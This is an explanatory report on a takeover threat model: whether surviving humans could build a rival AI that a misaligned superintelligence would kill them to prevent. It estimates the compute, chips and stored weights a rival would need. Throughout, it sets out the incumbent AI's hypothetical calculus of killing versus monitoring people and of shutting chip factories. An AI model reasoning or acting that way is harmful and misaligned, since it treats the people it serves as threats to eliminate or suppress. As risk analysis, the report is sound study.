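# The minimum compute, surviving chips and stored model weights needed to build a rival AI

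## The argument that surviving humans could build a rival AI

Artificial superintelligence is hypothetical AI that is substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task. Nobody has built one, though several AI companies say they mean to. Some researchers expect the first one to be misaligned, that is, to pursue goals its makers never intended, and think it might then kill everyone on Earth.

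Those who argue that a misaligned superintelligence would have reason to kill people usually say that it could use the land they live on and the matter and energy they are made of for its own goals. A second reason is that people who have built one superintelligence could build another, which might have different goals from the first and enough power to interfere with it. In this report, the incumbent AI is the misaligned superintelligence that already holds power, and a rival AI is a later AI, built by humans, that could harm or constrain the incumbent.

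The strength of this second reason depends on what it takes to build a rival AI. The incumbent AI can shut down the industry and ignore the people if a rival requires a national industry, but almost any group of survivors is a danger if a few old computers and a good idea are enough.

### Where the argument comes from

In a short passage of *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Nate Soares argues that surviving humans could build a rival AI. Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has studied the control of superintelligence for two decades. His post deals only with an AI that is wholly indifferent to people and other sentient life, and much of it is about resources. He argues that the biosphere holds energy worth burning, and that an AI that enclosed the sun to collect its output would freeze the Earth even if it wanted nothing from the people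 there.

Soares thinks those points are already sufficient, and then adds the one about rivals. He grants that humanity alone might stand no chance against a superintelligence, but "the next superintelligence humanity builds could in principle be a ..." It seems easier to him for a superintelligence to take people apart than to build all its infrastructure to withstand whatever they make next. He adds in a footnote that it also seems easier than monitoring them, though some people who replied to the post think policing humans would take a superintelligence almost no effort.

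The passage doesn't estimate how much hardware, how much time or how many people it would take to build the second superintelligence. It also describes people who have only just built a superintelligence and whom nobody is holding back. They still have their laboratories, data centres and engineers. Soares doesn't discuss whether the same reasoning applies to a few thousand survivors in a valley.

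MIRI's *The Problem* also argues, under the heading of competition for control, that people could at least threaten a superintelligence by building a second one with different goals, and that an AI with an easy way to get rid of all rivals permanently would probably take it. MIRI published the essay on its website in February 2025 and on the forum LessWrong that August. Later that year, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presented a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt. Among the ways AIs might cause extinction, it mentions a deliberate act "to prevent humans from making powerful competing AIs", but doesn't elaborate.

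These statements all come from one institute, and the treaty's acknowledgements thank Soares for his feedback, so their agreement is weak evidence that the argument is right. The treaty paper by Scher and colleagues is still useful because it supplies some of the numbers that the argument about rivals lacks. Anyone who wants to stop governments and companies from building a superintelligence has to work out what they would need to build it, and an incumbent AI guarding against a rival would have to work out nearly the same thing.

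### Four premises

The argument first assumes that people survive long enough to build a rival AI. MIRI thinks that exponentially growing, self-replicating machinery could make the Earth uninhabitable within a few months. In that case, people would die even if they posed no risk of building a rival. That risk matters only if the incumbent AI would otherwise let them live, perhaps because it has found better resources elsewhere.

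The survivors must also be able to reach the minimum compute. "Compute" means computing power, or the total calculation that a task uses, and the minimum compute is the least that would suffice for a given ability with the methods known at the time. No one can say how much a rival AI would need. Scher and colleagues set low limits on training in their treaty because, they write, nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous abilities.

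The third premise is that the resulting AI would matter to the incumbent AI. Soares claims only that it could "in principle". MIRI allows that a superintelligence may be too powerful to regard humans as threats, in which case MIRI expects people to die as a side effect of industrial growth. So even if the argument about rivals fails, people may not be safe.

Last, killing people has to be cheaper than preventing them from building. A little notation makes the comparison clearer. Let *p* be the chance that survivors produce a rival AI if the incumbent AI leaves them alone, and *L* what it would lose if they did. Let *K* be the cost of killing them, *M* the cost of a programme of prevention, and *q* the chance that they succeed in spite of it. Leaving them alone then costs *pL* on average, prevention costs *M* + *qL*, and killing costs *K*. Killing is the best of the three only if

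*K* < *pL* and *K* < *M* + *qL*.

The first two premises together mean that *p* is not negligible, and the third means that *L* is not negligible. The fourth is the second inequality. As an invented example, suppose that *p* is one in a million and that *L* is everything the incumbent AI owns. Its expected loss from leaving people alone is then a millionth of its wealth, so killing them is worthwhile if it costs less than that. But if prevention costs a billionth of its wealth and cuts the risk to one in a trillion, killing has to cost less than about a billionth to be worthwhile. A tiny *p* therefore doesn't refute the argument, nor does a tiny *K* prove it, because the result depends on how several very small quantities compare, and nobody has measured any of them.

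*K* also has to include whatever the incumbent AI would lose if people died. The indifferent AI that Soares describes would lose only their usefulness, but early on that could be considerable. A post on the blog of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the likely effects of advanced AI, points out that an AI takes a risk if it kills all humans before it can do everything its own supply chain requires. Until machines can run the mines, power stations and chip factories, killing the people who run them could also destroy the AI.

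This creates a timing problem. A rival AI is most dangerous soon after the takeover, when the incumbent AI has had little time to pull ahead, but that is also when the incumbent is most likely to need human labour. Years later the incumbent can do without people, but by then it may have little to fear from anything they could build. The argument needs a period in between when *K* is already low and *L* is still high. There may well be one, but none of the argument's proponents shows that there would be.

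### Weights, training and compute, with one model as the example

This section explains its vocabulary using DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. Newer models are more capable, but DeepSeek-R1 is large and anyone can download it.

A model of this kind consists of weights, which are numbers that a program combines with the user's text to calculate a reply. Scher and colleagues put the number of weights in modern systems at hundreds of billions to trillions. Whoever has the weights can run the model without training it. R1 is an open-weight model, meaning that DeepSeek published its weights, and copies are now on disks that the company does not control.

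DeepSeek produced those weights in two stages. In pre-training, the longer and more expensive stage, a model predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text, and the training program adjusts the weights after every batch to improve the predictions. Post-training is shorter and adds skills. For R1, much of it consisted of mathematics and programming problems with answers that a computer could check, and the program strengthened whatever had led to correct answers. DeepSeek then used R1's outputs to train some smaller models, a technique called distillation. Running a finished model is called inference.

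The unit of calculation is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single multiplication of two decimal numbers. FLOP/s is a rate, the number of such operations that a chip performs in a second. Scher and colleagues give R1's training as roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An H100, the Nvidia chip that has become the field's yardstick, can perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at the precision common in training, and perhaps 40% of that in a real training run. At that pace one H100 would need 10¹⁰ seconds for R1, a little over 300 years, and a thousand of them about four months. (Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, by the same paper's figure, which is some $31,000 each.)

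The total compute for a training run therefore determines how many chip-years it needs, but not how many chips. People who could wait longer could use fewer chips, provided that the chips kept working.

Analysts count the many types of AI chip in H100-equivalents, so a chip with twice the computing power of an H100 counts as two. The total doesn't reflect where the chips are or how fast they can exchange data, and a thousand H100-equivalents scattered over a continent are much worse for training AI than a thousand in one building.

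Inference takes far less compute than training, at about two operations per token for each weight in use. Even a model that used a trillion weights for every token would need only 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP for a thousand-token answer, one two-billionth of what R1's training took. Memory is the harder requirement, because the weights have to fit into the machine that runs them. Running R1 at full size and at a useful speed takes several data-centre chips working together.

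These training figures fall over time because algorithmic progress, meaning better methods or data, lowers the compute needed for a given ability. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed falls by a factor of about three each year. When an earlier model already had the ability, this decline is called catch-up progress.

### Four tasks of rising difficulty

"Building another AI" can mean several things, and they differ enormously in cost.

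The easiest option is to run a stored model, such as DeepSeek's R1. A group needs a copy of the weights, the software to run them, suitable chips and electricity, and it gets the model as DeepSeek released it. That might help a great deal with medicine or engineering. It would pose little threat to the incumbent AI, since any model that people had stored before the takeover already existed then and did not prevent it.

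A more ambitious group could improve the stored model through further post-training, distillation from a better model if it has one, or better software around it. This avoids pre-training but still requires people with the right skills. It is uncertain how much these methods could improve the model. Scher and colleagues worry that a future innovation could get much more out of post-training or inference, and might arrive with little warning.

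Training a comparable model from scratch is a much larger undertaking. For R1, it takes the full 300 or so H100-years of compute, minus any savings from newer methods, as well as training text and engineers who can keep a large run going for months.

The argument is about a fourth task, building an AI that could trouble a superintelligence. No one knows what this would require, because no one has done it. The figures for R1 and similar models apply to the other three tasks, and using them to estimate the requirements for a rival AI is extrapolation.

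If the best surviving model could do AI research, a group that managed to run it could also use it to help develop a rival AI. Scher and colleagues recognise a similar problem for their treaty, noting that once an AI can substantially automate AI development, limits on training no longer suffice and governments would have to control inference too. The survivors' prospects would therefore depend heavily on which model weights they had.

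### Three cases

It also matters who the survivors are. Three cases cover most of the range.

- **Case (a): an intact society that the incumbent AI watches.** The laboratories, power grid and chip factories still work, and the experts are alive. People in this position have far more compute than R1 took, and their difficulty is to use it unnoticed. What counts is breakout time, the time from a decision to build a forbidden capability to having it, set against the time that the incumbent AI needs to notice and step in.
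- **Case (b): a large society that gets no new chips.** Millions or billions of people remain, with electricity and plenty of engineers, but the factories that made advanced chips are gone or closed to them. They have the chips that already exist, and fewer each year as these fail.
- **Case (c): an isolated group of hundreds or thousands.** Its hardware is whatever it could salvage. It may or may not have a disk with a model's weights on it, or anyone who has ever trained a model.

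Soares's passage best fits case (a) with no one watching. But an incumbent AI could turn (a) into (b) without killing anyone, by shutting the chip factories. In case (b), fear of a rival gives the AI a reason to kill people only if the remaining chips are enough to build one. It gives the AI a reason to hunt down the last few thousand people only if a group like the one in case (c) could also build a rival.

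## How little computing power a human-level AI could need in principle

The human brain is the main reason to think that an isolated group with a few salvaged computers could be dangerous, even without a data centre. The brain runs on about 20 watts and does everything that people do with their minds, including AI research, so hardware equivalent to a brain must be enough for general intelligence. If an ordinary chip can calculate as much as a brain does, it might run a human-level AI, and survivors might own such a chip.

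The difficulty is that brains don't come with a FLOP/s rating, so someone has to estimate one.

### Estimates of the brain's computing power

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Joseph Carlsmith tried to estimate how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer to do any cognitive task a brain can do, given the right software. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts for the report, which he wrote for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving).

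He was looking for an amount that is enough, which may be much more than the minimum. In a companion article, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), he compares the problem to planning a brick bridge over a river that already has one. The builder can count the bricks in the old bridge to learn how many are enough, but a better design might need far fewer.

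Carlsmith puts most weight on an estimate that adds up the signals between brain cells. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, joined at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses. Neurons signal to each other with electrical pulses called spikes, and he thinks the average neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times a second. Multiplying synapses by firing rate gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes arriving at synapses each second. Simple models need about one FLOP to represent the effect of each arrival. He allows up to 100 in case these models leave out something important, which gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Divided among 10¹¹ neurons, the same range would allow 100 to a million FLOP/s per neuron for computing whether it fires.

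Learning is one of the larger uncertainties here, though he thinks it plausibly fits in the same range. He expects the brain's other signals, such as chemicals that diffuse between cells, to add little, mostly because they are slower or less precise than spikes.

One of Carlsmith's other methods starts with the computing power a computer needs to do roughly the job of one part of the brain, and scales it up to the whole brain. An image classifier called EfficientNet-B2 uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to label ten pictures a second. To scale up from this, Carlsmith guesses how much of the brain does similar work and how far the classifier falls short of human vision, and he calls these guesses "very made-up".

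Another method uses the brain's energy supply. Erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, a rule known as Landauer's principle, so an ideal computer running on the brain's 20 watts could perform at most about 7 × 10²¹ ordinary FLOP/s. This isn't a strict upper limit on the compute needed to match the brain, because the brain may not work through anything resembling FLOPs. He also reports two comparisons of how quickly brains and computers move information, but he hadn't checked them.

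| Starting point | FLOP/s for a whole brain | The same in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Spikes, synapses and models of neurons | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ | 0.01 to 100 |
| Retina, if it only detects edges and motion | 10¹² to 10¹⁵ | 0.001 to 1 |
| Retina, from neural networks that predict its firing | 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ | 10 to 100,000 |
| Visual cortex, from an image classifier | 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ | 0.01 to 300 |
| Energy supply and Landauer's principle | at most 7 × 10²¹ | 7 million |
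| Communication, compared with one 2017 data-centre chip | 10¹⁴ or less | 0.1 or less |
| Communication, compared with supercomputers | 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ | 10 to 300 |

Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match human thought, and gives less than a 10% chance that a computer would need more than 10²¹ FLOP/s. A single H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, so by his estimate it can probably do enough arithmetic.

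The evidence for this is weak, as Carlsmith acknowledges. He found no consensus among the experts, and he suspects that the ones he spoke to may have leaned towards low figures. Biologists have had a map of the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986, but when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the living worm across a wide range of conditions. He also describes how Jonas and Kording applied the usual methods of neuroscience to a simulated microprocessor that they could observe completely. They found interesting patterns but couldn't work out from them how the chip processes information. If neuroscientists are missing something comparable in the brain, the FLOP/s figures could be badly wrong in either direction.

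### The case for a single gaming card

Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, starts from Carlsmith's figures and reaches a lower estimate. By AGI (artificial general intelligence) he means a system that could invent new science and technology as capably as the mathematician John von Neumann did. He assumes that people already know how to build one and have had about three years to make it efficient. If so, he gives a 75% chance that a single gaming PC from January 2023, with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card, could run it at human speed.

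Byrnes first takes the amount of computation the brain does as an upper limit on what a human-level AI would need. He thinks evolution has given the brain some finely tuned machinery, but no more than a small team could work out by trial and error. Some researchers would object that the brain is full of such machinery and that programmers won't match it for a long time.

He then lowers the estimate. He prefers a figure of 10¹⁴ synapses to 10¹⁵, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ spikes through synapses each second, and he allows one FLOP per spike. In a model of cortical neurons that he finds plausible, synapses do little more than compute logical ANDs and ORs.

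He would then cut the estimate by perhaps another factor of 100, because programmers who understood the brain's learning method could write it directly for a chip instead of simulating neurons. Simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator as it multiplies two numbers takes a laptop thousands of times as much work as multiplying them directly. In December 2025 he added the example of the Super Nintendo, a 1990 game console that ran at about 3 megahertz. A programmer who wanted a perfect software copy of the console struggled to make one run at full speed on a 3-gigahertz PC. Rougher copies, good enough to play the games, had run on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s.

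Byrnes calls 10¹⁴ FLOP/s "a very conservative upper bound". An RTX 4090 can perform about 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. His figure includes a factor of 100 as a margin for error, which he admits he doesn't justify. Without that margin, the bound holds only if one FLOP per spike is about right, and Carlsmith's range extends a thousand times higher.

A chip also needs enough memory to store what the AI knows. Byrnes estimates the amount from GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. He guesses that its weights would compress to about 100 gigabytes, and that it holds 100 times as much as any person knows about the same subjects, such as grammar and celebrity gossip. A person's knowledge of those subjects would then take up one gigabyte, or roughly 10 billion bits. He thinks this knowledge occupies about a tenth of the cortex, so the whole cortex would hold at most about 10 gigabytes, or 100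 billion bits. As a check, someone who permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would end up with about the same amount.

That comes to a thousandth of a bit per synapse, which surprised Byrnes. His explanation is that synapses calculate as well as store, so a fact used in a thousand calculations may need a thousand synapses. Ten gigabytes fits in the card's memory. The card can read about 1,000 gigabytes a second, so it could read all of the AI's stored knowledge about 100 times a second.

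Byrnes published a correction in June 2024 that raised his limit on what a brain stores from 10 gigabytes to 100, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. He also corrected his confusion of useful information with storage capacity, since a learner may need a lot of spare room to keep track of unlikely ideas about the world until evidence favours one of them.

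Neither correction changed Byrnes's odds, because he had already allowed for errors of this kind, but he says the second made him take memory speed more seriously as a possible constraint. An RTX 4090 has only 24 gigabytes of memory, so an AI at his new limit would need five of them or have to keep fetching knowledge from somewhere slower.

### Sparse activity and slow memory

The strongest criticism of the gaming-card estimate appeared in the comments under the post. A graphics card reaches its rated speed only on dense matrix multiplication, which means multiplying large grids of numbers that contain few zeros. Brain activity is sparse, since most pairs of neurons are not connected and most neurons are silent at any moment. If a card simulated a brain using dense grids, most of its operations would be multiplications by zero.

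One commenter on Byrnes's post calculated that filling in the missing connections would turn 10¹⁴ synapses into at least 10¹⁵ grid entries. Updating them 100 times a second would take 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, a thousand times Byrnes's figure. Memory speed is also a problem, because somebody running a single mind fetches each weight for only one use, while a company serving many users at once can fetch it once for all of them. The commenter estimated that a single mind needs about a byte from memory for every FLOP, or 10¹⁴ bytes a second at Byrnes's figure. An RTX 4090 can fetch 10¹² bytes a second, so the job would take about 100 cards.

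Another commenter, an engineer who works on chips for running AI models, assumed one byte for each of 68 trillion synapses, or 68 terabytes in total. Holding that in fast memory would take roughly 960 Nvidia A100s (the generation before the H100), costing perhaps $50 million. Carlsmith mentions that memory also constrained a large brain simulation run by Eugene Izhikevich, who had nowhere to store its 10,000 terabytes of synaptic weights and had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step.

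Byrnes replied that these calculations estimate the compute needed to copy the brain's wiring onto a chip, which isn't necessary. If ten neighbouring synapses have an effect only when all ten fire together, a program can replace them with an entry in a lookup table. He also estimated that one forward and backward pass of GPT-3 takes about 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP. If a tenth of the cortex handles language and a thought takes 0.3 seconds, the brain uses about 3 × 10¹² FLOP on a roughly similar piece of thinking. On this comparison the brain is less efficient than GPT-3, so its huge number of synapses can't be a way of saving arithmetic.

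A commenter who redid the calculation got nearly equal figures, and argued that any circuit that runs quickly must take up a lot of storage. The engineer agreed that an AI probably wouldn't need the full 68 terabytes, but still thought one gaming graphics card wouldn't be enough.

Byrnes and the commenters never settled their disagreement, and they probably couldn't have, because it depends on whether some program can do what the brain does without the brain's layout. Byrnes's reply shows that such a program is conceivable. The commenters' figures apply if the best available design stays close to the biological one. David Dalrymple, one of the experts Carlsmith consulted, has also argued for about a thousand times Byrnes's figure, and the median forecast from 108 people on the forecasting site Metaculus was 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. These higher estimates come to a few hundred H100s at most. The difference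 between that and one gaming card hardly matters to a country that has kept its data centres, but it could matter a great deal to a few hundred people with salvaged hardware.

### What a lifetime of learning costs

All of these figures are for running an AI that somebody has already made. People also have to learn what they know, and the brain puts a number on this too. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a brain that works for 10⁹ seconds, or almost 32 years, performs

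10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ s = 10²⁴ FLOP.

Developers had passed this total by 2022. GPT-3 fell short of it, taking roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train, but Google's 2022 language model PaLM took about 2.5 × 10²⁴, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴. A single H100 running at 40% of its rated speed would need about 80 years to perform a lifetime's worth of computation, and a thousand of them would need a month. These times use Carlsmith's best guess, and his full range puts the lifetime total anywhere from 10²² to 10²⁶ FLOP.

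R1 was trained with four times the compute that Carlsmith's estimate implies for 32 years of brain activity, and on far more text than anyone could read, yet it couldn't do everything a capable 32-year-old can. So either the brain does more calculation than Carlsmith estimates, or it learns much more from each FLOP than R1 did.

Byrnes points out that in the 20 years it takes a newborn to become a competent engineer, the brain does about 20 times as much computation as it then does in a year of work. For AI systems, he cites Holden Karnofsky's estimate that the same ratio might be several hundred million. Carl Shulman's explanation is that, by the rules that hold for language models, a network as large as the brain would ideally learn for millions of years, and no animal lives that long. Byrnes thinks there is some truth in this but doubts that it explains most of the gap. If he is right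 about the gaming card and someone found a training method with the brain's ratio, 20 cards could train an AGI from scratch in a year, provided they could share the work.

Ajeya Cotra, who also worked at Open Philanthropy, used Carlsmith's figures in her *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020) to forecast when developers could afford to train an AI with as much effect on the world as the Industrial Revolution. When she posted the draft, she warned that the numbers were still "very much in flux". She made several estimates of the compute needed to train such an AI with 2020 methods, and two of them treat the brain itself as the trained system.

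Cotra's lifetime estimate counts the computation one brain does between birth and age 32. Epoch AI's 2022 summary of the report puts it at about 10²⁷ FLOP before adjustment and 10²⁸ after. That is at least a thousand times the product above, and the summary doesn't break down the difference. Cotra thought a low figure was implausible, partly because human inventions are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts. A low figure would also have made it quite likely that AlphaStar, DeepMind's 2019 AI for playing the video game *StarCraft II*, had enough compute to transform the world. She gave the lifetime estimate a weight of only 5%.

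Her evolution estimate covers the computation done by every nervous system since the first neurons. She assumed that about 10²¹ animals were alive at any one time and that the average one had the brain of a nematode worm, which performs about 10⁴ FLOP/s. Together they performed 10²⁵ FLOP/s, which adds up to 10⁴¹ FLOP over roughly a billion years, or 10¹⁶ seconds. She gave this estimate a weight of 10%.

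The unadjusted lifetime estimate is smaller than the evolution estimate by a factor of 10¹⁷. In the evolution estimate, all the worms together compute 10¹⁰ times as fast as one human brain, for 10⁷ times as long as a person takes to grow up. The estimates differ so much because they count different computation. The lifetime estimate starts with a child's brain that already learns well and leaves out the computation that produced it. The evolution estimate counts the whole blind search that produced such a brain, including lineages that didn't lead to humans.

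Anyone who builds an AI is somewhere between repeating evolution and copying how a brain learns. Engineers don't have to repeat evolution, because they can reason about designs and test them, and the text they train on already contains much of what evolved brains have worked out. But they can't copy the brain's way of learning, because nobody understands it well enough. Cotra gave 65% of her weight to estimates of the compute needed to train a network with the brain's processing power using the methods of 2020. These estimates centre on values between 10³² and 10³⁷ FLOP, and the lowest of those values is 25 million times the compute used to train R1.

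*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten, attributes most of the error in her forecast to one assumption, that better methods would make the same compute about 30% more effective each year. By its figures, the true gain was closer to threefold a year.

### What the existence proof leaves open

The human brain runs on 20 watts and learns from one lifetime of experience, so general intelligence is possible within those limits. An incumbent AI therefore can't assume that a small group's hardware could never be enough to build a rival. The chance that survivors produce one (*p* in the previous section) isn't zero even for a few hundred people with old gaming PCs.

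How far above zero it is depends on how hard the method is to find, and the brain provides little evidence about that. Byrnes's 75% applies only once people know how to build an AGI and have spent about three years improving it. His main doubt is that researchers might miss some principle that saves the brain a vast amount of computation, and make up for it with scale. They have relied heavily on scale so far. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits most of the improvement since 2020 to giant data centres, along with steadily better methods, and finds no change of paradigm as of 2026. People do run open-weight models on gaming cards, but none of those models is as capable as von Neumann was.

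Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, has made a much bolder guess about the minimum. He wouldn't be surprised if people eventually got AGI running on a home computer from 1995, though he doesn't know whether they would need a hundred years or a thousand to get close. He thinks a superintelligence could probably get AGI running on a 286, an Intel chip from 1982. Byrnes knows of no written argument for either claim, and doubts that the 16 megabytes of memory a 286 can use would hold enough knowledge.

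A superintelligence, unlike humans today, could well know how to run a human-level mind on a gaming graphics card. It could then judge much better than any human how likely a group of survivors would be to discover the method by chance.

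## How fast the training compute for a given ability is falling

Developers train their models with far more compute than the brain seems to need, but each year algorithmic progress lowers the compute required for a given ability. If this requirement falls fast enough, a group that cannot train one of today's models might be able to train an equally capable one in a few years.

### The yearly efficiency factor

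Analysts usually assume that the fall is exponential. If an ability takes *C*₀ of training compute now, then after *t* years it takes

*C*(*t*) = *C*₀ / *r*ᵗ,

where *r* is the yearly efficiency factor. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. With *r* = 3, its equal would take 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP a year later and 4.4 × 10²³ a year after that. Some researchers give a halving time instead. A halving time of *h* months means that *r* = 2^(12/*h*), so eight months corresponds to an *r* of 2.8.

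Researchers estimate *r* in two ways. They can choose a level of ability, pick out each model that reached it with less compute than any earlier one, and fit a line to those models' compute over time. Or they can fit an equation in which a model's score depends on both its compute and its release date, and get *r* from the effect of the date. Both methods require knowing how much compute each model took, which companies often keep secret.

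In an early measurement, Hernandez and Brown rebuilt 15 popular image classifiers and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, the best classifier of 2012, had fallen 44-fold by 2019, which makes *r* about 1.7. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that such results depend heavily on the chosen level of ability. Old methods can reach an easy level with a little more compute, so new methods seem to save little. Old methods may never reach a hard level, in which case nearly all the progress is attributed to the new methods.

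### Estimates from 1.6 to 60 times a year

For language models, the standard historical estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They used about 231 models published between 2012 and 2023, with scores for how well each predicted the next token in standard collections of text. They began with a known formula for a model's loss, which is a measure of how badly it predicts:

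*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β.

Here *N* is the number of weights, *D* is the number of tokens in the training text, *E* is the loss that no model can avoid, and the other letters are constants. Ho and colleagues let each weight and each token count for more each year, and estimated the yearly increase that best fitted the data. They found that the compute needed for a given loss had halved about every 8 months, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. That makes *r* about 2.8, close to the threefold fall that Scher and colleagues assumed in their draft treaty.

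This estimate stops in 2023 and covers only pre-training. In December 2025, Ho and other researchers at Epoch AI tried again with newer models and a broader measure of ability, an index that combines many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models). They assumed that

ability = *k* × log(training compute) + *b*,

where *b* stands for the quality of a model's methods and data. Once they had *k*, they could work out *b* for every model and see how fast it rose. But *k* came from only 12 models, all in Meta's Llama series. Anson Ho reports the results in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). The main method gives an *r* of 6, with 95% intervals that run from 2 to 50 across different families of models. Two other methods give 20 and 10, and the range for the last of these is 2 to 400.

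Aaron Scher of MIRI, who also worked on the draft treaty, got higher figures in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025). He took models from 2023 to 2025, with Epoch AI's estimates of their compute and their average scores on ten benchmarks. For each level of ability, he fitted a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them. The median of these lines gives an *r* of 16, and a weighted average gives 57, which he rounds to 60. He expected an *r* of 20 for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

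As a check, he compared two of Alibaba's Qwen models released seven and a half months apart. The newer one took about a tenth of the compute and scored higher. At that rate, the compute needed for a given score would fall about fortyfold in a year.

The trend lines for different levels of ability range from a twofold fall in compute a year to a 30,000-fold one. The steepest begins with xAI's Grok 3, which used an enormous amount of compute. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with far less, but training methods had not improved that much in a week. One commenter argued that Grok 3 and a large Llama model accounted for most of the result. Scher ran the numbers again without them, and the weighted average dropped only to 44-fold a year, while the median stayed at 16-fold. The commenter conceded the point and forecast a 13-fold fall on the same measure over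 the next year, but still thought the measure exaggerated the real rate.

Ho now guesses that *r* is around 10 once post-training is included, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50, but says he might give a different number on another day. He also compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025. The two took about the same training compute, but gpt-oss-20b does much better on a test of general knowledge, which suggests an *r* of 2 to 5. Byrnes notes in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and can see figures that outsiders can't, guessed about 4 in 2025.

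The newest estimate, from Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), is much lower. Patel and Han chose a published training recipe and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on every combination, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. From the oldest recipe and collection to the newest, the compute needed for a given score fell by a factor of 1.57 a year, with error bars from 1.49 to 1.65. Their largest training runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than a hundred-thousandth of what R1 took.

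The choice of *r* makes a great difference to how long a group would have to wait:

| *r* | Estimate | Years for a 10-fold fall | 100-fold | 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | Patel and Han, small models | 4.9 | 9.8 | 14.7 |
| 3 | Ho and colleagues, rounded up | 2.1 | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| 6 | Epoch AI, December 2025 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| 16 | Scher, median | 0.8 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| 60 | Scher, weighted average | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.7 |

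One H100 would need a little over 300 years to train R1, so the compute required would have to fall about 300-fold for one H100 to do it in a year. At these rates, that would take between a year and a half and twelve years.

### Why the estimates differ

Scher's figures are for catch-up progress, in which developers reach an ability that someone else's model already has. Once a company has released a model with a new ability, its competitors know that the ability is possible, may learn how the company did it, and can use the model to write training text for their own. A developer working towards an ability that no existing model has gets none of this help. Progress towards new abilities is also harder to measure, because someone would have to use an enormous amount of compute on the old methods to find out how much the new ones save.

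Counting distilled models can understate the compute needed to catch up, because they learn from models that have already been trained. DistilBERT, a small language model that learned from a larger one called BERT, kept 97% of BERT's abilities and took 3% of the compute, but the 3% leaves out the compute used to train BERT. Ho's December 2025 estimate excludes the models known to be distilled, while Scher includes them because he thinks developers will normally use existing models to train new ones. His choice is reasonable for an industry in which somebody is always training a stronger model, but a cut-off group could use only the models it had stored.

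Much of the fall in compute may come from better training text. In *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, Beren Millidge argues that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for the gains that growth in compute doesn't explain. Developers once trained on barely filtered web pages, but now they filter the pages heavily and add text generated for the tasks they care about. Patel and Han found that better data cut the compute needed 12-fold between 2019 and 2025, and that better training recipes cut it 3.7-fold. Together, the two cut it only about 15-fold, much less than the 44-fold that multiplying them would suggest.

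Developers also train for the benchmarks, which raises a model's scores by more than its usefulness and makes the fall in compute look faster than it is. Ho thinks this justifies only slightly more doubt about the high figures, because newer models improve at other things too. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, also distort the comparison. They score higher for the same training compute because they use more compute for inference, and a group with few chips would need that extra compute whenever it used the model.

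The statistics may also be wrong. One of Ho's papers assumes that every laboratory has equally good methods at a given time, which he now says is clearly false. Parker Whitfill has argued that the resulting growth rate could be up to nine times too high, which Ho calls potentially devastating. Ho still thinks the compute needed falls severalfold each year, because different approaches keep giving that result. But these approaches share many weaknesses, and Patel and Han's experiment, which avoids some of them, gives a much lower rate.

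### The cost of retraining GPT-2

OpenAI trained the language model GPT-2 in 2019, and hobbyists now compete to match it as cheaply as possible. Willison (2026) quotes figures from Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, who runs one of these competitions. Training GPT-2 took 168 hours on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips and cost about $43,000, at $8 an hour per chip. In January 2026, Karpathy spent about $73 to train a model that beat GPT-2's average score on 22 tests, using eight H100s for 3.04 hours. The cost had fallen 600-fold in seven years, or by a factor of about 2.5 each year.

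The leaderboard of his project, nanochat, lists a time of 2.76 hours for 5 February 2026. The latest figure is 1.65 hours, or about $40 at the same hourly price. That figure comes only from a machine-written page of June 2026, lzwjava's *NanoChat Training Summary and Status*.

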